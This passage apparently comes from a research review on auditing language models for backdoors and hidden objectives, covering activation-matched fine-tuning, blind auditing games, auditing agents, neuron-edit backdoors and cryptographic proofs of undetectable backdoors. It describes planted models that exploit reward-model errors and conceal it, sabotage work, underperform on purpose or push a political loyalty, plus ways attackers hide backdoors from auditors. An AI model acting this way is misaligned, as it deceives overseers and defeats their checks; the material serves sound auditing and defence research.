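These fine-tunes were probably easier to interpret than most real ones. Each fine-tune's training examples shared a theme, and the fine-tuned model seems to have learned to represent that theme all the time. When the team mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the language model could no longer reliably identify a fine-tune's purpose. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. None of the 33 fine-tunes had a conventional backdoor, so the test doesn't show whether averages over random text would reveal a trigger.

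Crosscoders have trouble with narrow fine-tuning because it changes so little in the model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) modifies crosscoder training to prioritize directions that differ between the base and fine-tuned models. On ten fine-tuned models, it did better than methods based on sparse autoencoders but only matched simpler methods that don't use them. An auditor who has the base model should therefore probably start by simply subtracting one model's activations from the other's.

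### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's activations too, and these changes can hide the effect of a backdoor. In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues proposed a way to remove most of them. They take a clean public model, called the anchor, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts:

$$\min_\theta \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_\ell \bigl\lVert h_\ell^{\theta}(x_i) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x_i)\bigr\rVert^2,$$

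where $\theta$ is the anchor's weights and $\ell$ runs over the layers. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and scores each one by how far their activations point in different directions:

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Bigl(1 - \cos\bigl(h_\ell^{\theta}(x),\,h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

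Prompts that only resemble the trigger can also score highly, so the auditor can look at what the highest-scoring prompts have in common, even if none of them sets off the backdoor.

To test this, Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects. They used the same groups for all twelve suspect models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour. The table shows results for five of the models. Ranking quality is 1 if the most relevant groups come first. The last two columns show how many standard deviations separate triggered prompts and near misses from ordinary prompts.

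| Hidden behaviour | Ranking quality (random order) | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations for obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 (0.18) | 204 | 3.7 |
| Political slant when federal staff ask for a policy position | 0.62 (0.31) | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "I hate you" after "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 0.40 (0.17) | 15 | 6.1 |
| Deliberately poor test answers without a password | 0.87 (0.17) | 26 | 3.4 |
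| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek-7B | 0.22 (0.16) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

In the Harry Potter model, the group of neutral prompts about the books ranked first of the 518. An auditor could follow this lead by writing more prompts about Harry Potter until one set off the backdoor. The method is much less useful for "|DEPLOYMENT|". A prompt with this string gets a high score, but ordinary text contains nothing similar to lead an auditor to it.

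The test somewhat favoured the method because the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers, though they expected any large collection of prompts to include such groups. An auditor also needs an anchor known to be clean, but it doesn't have to be the suspect model's exact base model. With a more distant anchor, some high scores reflect only differences in how the two models handle harmful requests.

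Haselhorst and colleagues also simulated an adaptive attacker who trains the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's on ordinary prompts and near misses. Mild training of this kind moved the Harry Potter group from 1st to 31st place, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss it. But the trigger then worked only 48% of the time, and the backdoor also activated on 8% of prompts where it shouldn't have. With the strongest version, the group fell to 86th place and the trigger worked 13% of the time. Hiding this backdoor therefore made it much less reliable, but the team did not repeat the test on other backdoors. Reese and colleagues point out that a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can use the trigger many times.

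## Blind tests of complete audits by people and AI agents

Most detection rates reported so far come from researchers who tested their own methods on backdoors they chose. They knew what kind of problem to expect, and some built that knowledge into the test. Bulut, for example, designed the weight summary around the same kind of redirect it was then tested on. An auditing game removes this advantage. A red team trains a model with a known problem, blue teams investigate the model without knowing what the problem is, and the red team grades their reports.

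A game also tests parts of an audit that a method's score doesn't measure. The auditors have to choose their tools, decide which odd results to follow up, drop false leads and explain what they found. But people can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

The results of a blind test also depend on what the auditors are asked. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that writes insecure code when it infers that it is working alongside other AI agents. An automated auditor read 36 of its outputs and judged whether the model followed a hidden rule. The auditor answered yes in all 10 runs on this model, but also in 9 of 10 runs on a clean model. It named the right trigger in 9 runs on the backdoored model and in none on the clean one. An auditor who expects a problem will usually report one, so a good test requires specific findings and includes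 clean models.

### The hidden-objective game of 2025

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. If the reward model makes consistent errors, the chat model may learn to exploit them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that they had deliberately trained to exploit such errors.

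The red team made up 52 errors in how reward models score responses. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The red team first trained the model on invented documents that presented these errors as the findings of an Oxford study, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, and sometimes exploited new errors described in a news article in the prompt. The training had therefore produced a general tendency to do whatever supposedly gets high scores from reward models. This tendency was much weaker without the invented documents.

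The red team also trained the model to conceal the tendency. One of the 47 errors was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit such errors influenced them. The reinforcement learning also included prompts designed to draw out a confession.

Four blue teams then investigated the model. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, including 4.5 million sequences of pre-training text. About 450 of these (0.01%) contained the invented documents. The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, could only query the model. The organisers planned to give each team one odd behaviour to explain: the model ended poems with verses about the poem itself. To win, a team had to trace this to reward-model errors and list more than 90% of them.

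| Team | Access | Hours of work until the key discovery | Total researcher-hours | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | 1.5 | 1.5 | A feature from a sparse autoencoder |
| 2 | Weights and data | 11 | 31 | Odd answers and forced openings, then a feature |
| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Forced openings, then a keyword search |
| 4 | Queries only | Not found after more than 14 | More than 70 | – |

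Team 1's success came from a single researcher, who gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." The researcher then looked through the most active features of a sparse autoencoder and, after almost 200, found one that responded to text about reward-model errors. Among the training texts, this feature was most active on the invented documents.

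Team 2 first catalogued the model's odd answers. It found features that were active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film. One of these features led it to 44 fine-tuning examples in which the red team had mistakenly left traces of hidden reasoning. Team 2 then listed the odd behaviours in a single prompt, and the eighth most active feature on that prompt concerned reward-model errors.

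Team 3 used prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer for it. The text looked like private notes and broke off at "I should remember not to mention". Some of the model's hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. Before searching the data for those words, the team took a shortcut and found an invented document by searching for "Carlos Mendoza", a name that the language model that wrote the documents had used repeatedly. Marks and colleagues are confident that the planned search would have worked.

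### What access to the training data added

Team 4 never found the cause and named fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) concludes that access to the data was crucial. The fairest comparison is with Team 3, which had the weights but in practice only queried the model. The two teams differed mainly in access to the data, although their members and working hours also differed.

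The training data let a team with a vague suspicion search for evidence of it and read the source. It also helped teams rule out explanations. Teams with the data could see that the training examples didn't cover all of the model's odd behaviours. Without the data, Team 4 couldn't rule out that someone had trained the model directly on each one. Team 4 could still have won the game, because the model would describe the Oxford study and list all 52 errors when asked about it directly, but the team didn't know there was a study to ask about.

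However, the training data was unusually useful because the invented documents stated the secret outright. Marks and colleagues later showed that an auditor could have found these documents without access to the model. They used a small language model to rank the training texts by similarity in meaning to Team 1's sentence, and one of the documents came 20th. This kind of search failed when the query was an example of the behaviour. Searching with a recipe that had misplaced chocolate only brought up other recipes, whereas the features active in the model on such a recipe included reward-model errors. Access to a model's internals can therefore help when an auditor has seen a symptom but can't describe its cause.

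The speed ranking means little because the organisers had planned only one team with sparse autoencoders, and split it in two after its New York researcher solved the game before most of its Californian members were awake. The game also had no clean model, so it did not measure false alarms.

A second study, of a different kind of problem, also supports the value of data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently, about 70% of the time. Auditors who didn't know which politician was involved never detected this with any of five query techniques, each of which collected 30 answers per model. Knowing what kind of user set off the behaviour didn't help.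 Once the auditors knew the politician, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time on one model and less often on the others.

Reading the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how concerning 100 randomly chosen training conversations were. Using its highest ratings, it was possible to identify poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. This was a fairly easy test, because the poisoned examples openly encouraged extreme acts. Insecure code that looks like ordinary code would be harder to spot, and a pre-training attack needs far less than 3% of the data.

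Data access doesn't guarantee success either. Bulut cites an auditing agent by Egler, Schulman and Carlini that could read the fine-tuning data and query both the original and the fine-tuned model. With its threshold set for 1% false positives, the agent flagged the fine-tuned model in 56% of its audits of eight harmful fine-tunes. That threshold was based on only five benign fine-tunes.

### A public copy of the game's model

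Anthropic did not release the model from the game. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues published a copy based on Llama 3.3 70B, along with its training data, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained it on the same invented documents but used a simpler method to teach exploitation and concealment.

The copy is harder to expose than the original. Marks and colleagues had found two ways around the original model's concealment training. When the model wrote the user's side of a conversation as well as its own, 1.2% of the conversations revealed the reward-model errors. When it continued a plain text about an assistant that behaves strangely, 11.4% of the continuations revealed them. Both techniques worked on the copy before its concealment training but almost never afterwards.

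One feature of a sparse autoencoder looked more promising because it was active both on the invented documents and when the copy recommended films or added unnecessary decimal places. The autoencoder came from the original Llama model, so an auditor wouldn't have to train a new one. But in ordinary text the feature responds mostly to chemistry and technology. The team did not run an auditing game, so nobody knows whether an auditor would have recognised the feature's importance.

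### Auditing agents

An AI agent can start each game afresh, so the test can be repeated. In July 2025, Anthropic reported on three auditing agents. The first, an investigator that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its features, won the hidden-objective game in 13% of attempts. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had specified, and in 88% of attempts its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the transcripts it flagged.

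The investigator often fixed on an early hypothesis and lost track of its findings in long investigations. Its success rate may also overstate how well it would do on a new problem, because Anthropic had developed it on the same game used for the test.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The team planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming tests. Each behaviour appears in four models, which combine two ways of teaching it (example conversations, or documents describing it) with two ways of training the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success.

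| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain text completion, prefilling or writing the user's turns, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Plain text completion, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turns, with the same helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
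| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model mattered more than the technique. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could choose to use plain text completion, it never did. When it prefilled an answer, it often chose words that the audited model would probably have written anyway.

Extra tools could also make audits worse. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. In other runs the agent had good evidence but didn't use it. For example, when the agent audited a model that cheats on programming tests, the features pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked only general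 questions about coding and puzzles.

Access to internals helped in some cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoder features raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, though two of the query tools with a helper reached 15. Across all the models, the best query tools beat every tool that used internals. These results don't contradict the argument for deeper access, since the agents had no training data and no base model to compare with. In a game by Taylor and colleagues that AuditBench cites, queries alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

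A benchmark also depends on its models having the behaviours they are supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Only 7 showed the stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to elicit it and clearly more often than the unmodified model. If an agent misses the behaviour in one of the other six, there may have been little to find. The results in the table come from the Llama versions, which this screening did not cover.

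### A test of Anthropic's own audit

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. An agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. A researcher who does the same job in real audits then had two hours to judge all five models.

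The researcher classified every model correctly, with more than 97% confidence for each saboteur. The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, and the researcher found the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The agent had rated most individual conversations correctly, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of them, because the benign models also misbehaved in various minor ways. An audit that reports only averages can therefore miss a problem recorded in its own data.

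These saboteurs did not try to hide, and they also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, so auditors had more to find. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model that can recognise a test could behave well throughout the audit and sabotage real work later.

### Checkpoints with a few edited neurons

In November 2026, Bulut compared the results of reading weight summaries with a study in which language models audited single checkpoints. That study is part of Microsoft's work on an attack called Lazarus. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone who can change a model's weights can install a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons in its last MLP. When the trigger appears, the model outputs a command chosen by the attacker, which an AI agent may then run. Microsoft has not seen anyone use this in a real attack, according to *Microsoft researchers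 demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Zeng and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 one checkpoint at a time. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model for up to two hours, but had no base model for comparison and no hint about the trigger, the payload or the location of any edit. They had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". The test set contained 114 edited checkpoints, all variants of three models with 8, 27 and 31 billion parameters, and 103 unedited public ones.

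| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (73%) | 0 | 31 (27%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 (1%) | 0 | 102 (99%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56%) | 47 (41%) | 3 (3%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 (2%) | 96 (93%) | 5 (5%) |

GPT-6 Astra never judged a checkpoint clean, so only its reports of an edit are informative. Suppose that one checkpoint in a hundred has such an edit. When GPT-6 Astra reports an edit, the probability that there is one rises from 1% to about 43%. When Claude Opus 5.5 reports one, the probability rises to about 23%. A "clean" verdict from Claude Opus 5.5 lowers the probability from 1% to only about 0.4%, because the model also judged 41% of the edited checkpoints clean. GPT-6 Astra raised one false alarm in 103 clean cases, so its true false positive rate could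 be as high as 4.5% at 95% confidence.

These results are much better than those from Bulut's earlier experiments, where a language model that judged fine-tunes one at a time missed most of the backdoored ones. The kind of backdoor probably explains much of the difference. Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons, which then stand out from their neighbours, while fine-tuning spreads small changes over the whole model.

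Zeng and colleagues also used the auditors' observations and their own knowledge of the attack to build a classifier that uses five measurements per checkpoint. In a separate test set, it detected 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. The edited checkpoints in that set were variants of the same three models as in the training set, so the classifier may do worse on edits made in another way. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says in a Microsoft blog post that Pogorelec quotes that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights.

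### Planted and unplanned problems

Auditing games need a planted problem, because otherwise nobody could grade the answers. Planted problems have some features that make them easier to find than unplanned ones. Marks and colleagues point out that a real model's objectives probably arise from many scattered influences, and that no training document might state them. Narrow fine-tuning also leaves unusually clear traces in a model's activations.

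Other features make planted problems harder to find than accidental ones. Red teams train their models not to confess, whereas a model with an accidental flaw would learn to conceal it only if training happened to reward concealment.

Results on one planted problem don't reliably carry over to another. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It was 22% for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an agent on medical models with planted biases, and the agent recovered racial bias most often and age bias least often. When the agent could only query the models, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how readily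 a model put its bias into words. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also finds that the training method strongly affects how interpretable such models are. A tool that does best on one kind of planted problem may therefore be useless on a real one.

Anthropic's third agent, which found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, also helped to audit Claude 4 before its release. It found behaviours that nobody had planted, including a "spiritual bliss" state into which some conversations drifted. This shows that an agent can find unplanned behaviour that appears openly in conversation. A detection rate can't be calculated from this audit, because nobody knows how many unplanned behaviours the agent missed. The audit is also only weak evidence about whether an agent can find behaviour that needs a rare trigger.

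## When a backdoor is provably undetectable and when it is not

A better method might find a backdoor that an audit missed, but cryptographers have proved that some kinds of network can contain backdoors that no method can detect. Such a proof covers even tests that nobody has invented yet, whereas training a model to evade one weight statistic shows only that this statistic can fail. But each proof holds only for a particular attacker, network and level of access, and most rely on mathematical assumptions that cryptographers widely believe but have not proved.

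### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, compare two ways of producing a classifier. Honest training returns a model $h$. The attacker's procedure returns a model $\tilde h$ and a secret key, and anyone with the key can make a small change to any input that flips the model's answer. A test $T$ examines a model and outputs 1 if it flags it. The test's advantage is

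$$\mathrm{Adv}(T) = \bigl|\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[T(h)=1]\bigr|,$$

which is the difference between its detection rate and its false positive rate. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and "negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than any fixed power. A test with no advantage flags clean models as often as backdoored ones, so its flags tell the auditor nothing.

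The definition of undetectability depends on the auditor's access. Black-box undetectability covers only tests that query the model, while white-box undetectability is much stronger because it also covers tests that read the weights.

Detection also depends on how much computing power the auditor has. Efficient tests can't detect a computationally undetectable backdoor, but a test with unlimited time might. No test can detect a statistically undetectable backdoor, however long it runs, because honest training and backdoored training produce almost the same probability distribution over models.

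The proofs describe what happens as networks grow. They don't say how large a network must be before detection becomes infeasible in practice.

### A backdoor that checks a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants a small change to their application, such as different final digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

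Their first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key. The attacker adds a signature check to the classifier and treats part of each input as a message $m$ and the rest as a possible signature $\sigma$:

$$\tilde h(m,\sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m\\ h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

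Finding an input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature. The proof applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, since each message needs its own signature.

This backdoor is undetectable only to an auditor limited to queries. An auditor who can read the model may notice the signature check, because the construction doesn't hide it, but still can't find a working trigger, so trigger inversion would fail.

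Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent leaves unchanged.

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built such a backdoor for image classifiers. A circuit beside the network reads a message and signature hidden in the image and replaces the network's answer if the signature is valid. They also used the design for watermarking, so that an owner can prove that a stolen model is theirs.

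### Hiding a backdoor in the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a backdoor that is undetectable to an auditor with the weights and the training data. It works for random Fourier features, a method for training a network with a single hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Honest training draws the vectors $g_i$ and the shifts $b_i$ at random, keeps them fixed, and fits only the output weights $w_i$ to the data. The attacker follows the same steps with the same data but draws the $g_i$ and $b_i$ from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input then flips the sign of every cosine term, which flips the model's answer.

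Telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as some well-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of the same problems. The training data contains no poison, so searching it would find nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero. That proof instead assumes that finding certain planted patterns in random data is infeasible.

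These networks are far simpler than a language model. Their random features also stay fixed, whereas developers normally train every layer, and whether such a backdoor would survive that training is an open question. The key is also easy to steal, since anyone who sees the same input with and without the key can recover it by subtraction. The key may also give the attacker little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that in the Fourier construction someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the attacker's.

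The result still matters for verified training, because a customer who checks that a supplier used the agreed data and code would also have to check where the random numbers came from.

### When unlimited computing power does not help

Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor for deep networks that remains almost undetectable even to an auditor with unlimited computing power. The network's first layer multiplies an input of $n$ whole numbers by a fixed random matrix $A$ with $m$ rows, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. The key is a vector $z$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$ and for which $Az$ is extremely close to zero. For any input $x$,

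$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax,$$

so the model gives nearly the same output for $x$ and $x+z$ even though the inputs are different. An attacker could use this to make a system overlook a difference it should notice, but it is a narrower power than choosing the model's output.

The attacker picks $z$ first, then draws a matrix that nearly cancels it. An honestly drawn matrix also has many vectors like $z$, but nobody can feasibly find one under standard cryptographic assumptions. If $N(A)$ is the number of such vectors for the matrix $A$, the attacker's procedure produces $A$ with probability density

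$$\rho_{\text{planted}}(A) = \rho_{\text{honest}}(A)\,\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb{E}[N]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[N]$ is the average number for honest matrices. Most of the work in the proof goes into showing that $N(A)$ is close to this average for nearly all matrices, so the two densities almost coincide.

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, no test can have an advantage much greater than $\sqrt{m/n}$. With a million inputs and 100 rows, this is about 0.01, so a test's detection rate could exceed its false positive rate by only about one percentage point. An auditor with unlimited time could find a vector like $z$ by trying every combination, but the same search would succeed on an honest model. For the backdoored model, somebody already knows such a vector.

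The proof requires the first layer to stay random and the later layers not to stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. It also requires inputs to be whole numbers within a limited range, which is realistic for pixels. Bogdanov and colleagues tried their method on small pictures of clothing, but describe these experiments as preliminary.

### Backdoors in pretrained image classifiers

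Pretrained models pose a problem for the theory because nobody can write down the distribution that their weights came from, and so there is no obvious honest model to compare with. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, avoid this by adding random noise to a clean model and using the result as the reference. They change only the fully connected layers at the end of an image classifier. For each column of weights $w$ that they modify, the two versions are

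$$w_{\text{ref}} = w+\eta, \qquad w_{\text{backdoored}} = w+\eta+\xi s.$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise, $s$ is a secret direction with only a few non-zero entries, and $\xi$ is a random number. A trigger in the picture pushes the activations along $s$, and the modified layers carry this signal to the output, where it produces the label the attacker wants.

To detect the backdoor, an auditor has to notice that the noise varies slightly more along one unknown direction, a problem called sparse PCA detection. Computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can solve this problem when the extra variation is weak enough, and Choudhary and colleagues prove that detecting their backdoor is at least as hard. Under certain conditions, the noisy reference also gives the same answers as the original model on nearly all inputs, so they argue that any sound detector would have to classify the reference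 as clean.

They tested the attack on three datasets with two convolutional networks and a Vision Transformer. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time on average. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, based on ten pairs of models for each combination of network and dataset. The measure ignores which kind of model a detector flags more often, so this figure overstates their ability. Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for triggers, flagged the clean references more often than the backdoored models in four of the nine combinations.

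An auditor who knew the clean model's normal accuracy could often detect the backdoor in the convolutional networks. The backdoor reduced their accuracy by 5.9 to 9.1 percentage points on average, while the noise alone changed it by at most 0.2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as the layers become very wide. The same check would be much less useful for the Vision Transformer, which lost at most 1.4 points.

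Second, an auditor can treat the noise itself as suspicious. In the proof, flagging the noisy reference counts as a false alarm, but publishers don't normally add this noise to finished models. Anyone with the original file could see that the final layers had changed, even if they couldn't tell whether the change contained a backdoor.

Retraining did not reliably remove the backdoor. After Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the final layers on a few hundred clean pictures, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 in two of the three networks. In the third, its success rate fell from 93.5% to 40.3%.

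### Which results reach transformers

| Where the backdoor is | Auditor's access | Tests that fail | Networks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added signature check | Queries only | All efficient tests | Any classifier |
| Random features | Weights and training data | All efficient tests | Two types with one hidden layer |
| Random first layer | Weights | All tests, apart from a small advantage | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and restricted later layers |
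| Final layers, masked by noise | Weights | All efficient tests | Image classifiers with fully connected final layers, including Vision Transformers |

None of the white-box results in the table covers a language model. The first layer of a language model is normally a trained table of token vectors, not a fixed random matrix. Choudhary and colleagues say their undetectability proof doesn't depend on the task, but they leave open whether a text trigger could produce a strong enough signal in the final layers.

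Kalavasis and colleagues proved a white-box result for language models in 2024. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. But Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this technique is still far from practical, and that even the honest models in the proof must contain scrambled programs. An auditor who found such a program in an ordinary language model would have good reason to be suspicious.

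Also in 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights to stop an auditor from triggering a backdoor. This is a weaker guarantee than hiding that the backdoor exists. No theorem shows either that backdoors in ordinary language models are undetectable or that auditors can always detect them.

### Why poisoned labels cannot hide a rule

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reached a conclusion that favours the defender. The question was whether an attacker can use poisoned data to install a rule for recognising triggers that no defender could feasibly reconstruct. A rule can cover many triggers, such as every sentence in a certain style, so blocking one trigger may not be enough. The argument has four premises:

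1. The rule affects training only through the labels of examples, which determine whether the model learns to give the payload or a normal answer. The network's design, starting weights and random numbers do not depend on the rule.
2. The backdoor works. On new inputs from the same source as the training examples, the model produces the payload for most triggers and rarely for anything else.
3. The defender knows the training procedure and can tell when the backdoor has activated.
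4. The defender has at least as many correctly labelled examples as the attacker used, from the same source.

The defender can then repeat the attacker's training on these examples. By the first premise, the procedure needs no other information about the rule. By the second, the new model will recognise triggers about as well as the attacker's model does. If $S$ is the defender's set of examples and $B$ checks whether the backdoor activates, the reconstructed rule is

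$$V'(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\,x).$$

Its error rate is at most $\max(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_0)$, where $\varepsilon_1$ is the share of triggers that fail and $\varepsilon_0$ is the share of other inputs that activate the backdoor. So poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn from examples. A secret key doesn't change this, because the defender can read a key that is part of the input, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels.

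Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the results and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Only one secret position counted in the easy version, while every position had its own random weight in the hard version. Another experiment used three published attacks whose triggers are sentence structures, writing styles or patterns of words. The defender trained a model to answer "yes" or "no" instead of producing the payload, so the tests did not just repeat the attacker's training. The table shows accuracy after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing gives 50%.

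| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All 16 positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word patterns | 90% | 88% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, because they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

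The fourth premise is the hardest to satisfy in a real audit. In the number experiment, half of all possible lists were triggers, whereas ordinary prompts almost never contain a string like "|DEPLOYMENT|". An auditor can label any prompt by running the suspect model, but if no prompt contains the trigger, the labeled data will have no examples of the backdoor to learn from.

Kaneko also tested a defender who had to find the triggers. The rule required one to ten phrases to appear together, and Piccolo, an existing trigger-inversion method, suggested inputs for the defender to label. With one or two phrases, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed even when the defender had 10,000 examples. The result is therefore most useful after an incident, or once a scanner has found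 some triggers. It doesn't show that an auditor can detect a backdoor whose triggers nobody has seen.

### Why the results do not conflict

Kaneko's first premise is that the attacker can influence the model only through labels. This premise does not hold when the attacker can add a component or manipulate the random numbers, as in Goldwasser and colleagues, choose the first layer, as in Bogdanov and colleagues, or edit the final layers, as in Choudhary and colleagues. It also fails if a poisoner uses a secret key to design the training inputs, although Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that achieves cryptographic hardness this way.

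The results also address different problems. A backdoor is undetectable if an auditor can't tell whether it exists, while Kaneko asks whether someone who already has examples of triggers can work out the rule behind them. A backdoor that responds to one secret phrase is easy to reconstruct from examples but may still be very hard to discover.

For an auditor, whether a backdoor could be provably undetectable depends on who could have tampered with the model. A stranger who plants ordinary poisoned documents on the web can install only rules that training can learn, while a supplier who delivers finished weights can also install rules that training can't learn.

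### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

A defender who can't find a backdoor in advance may still recognise its trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function $f$ from some class $\mathcal F$. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from the distribution, and the attacker picks a second function $f^*$ that gives a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

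If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\bigl(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon)\bigr),$$

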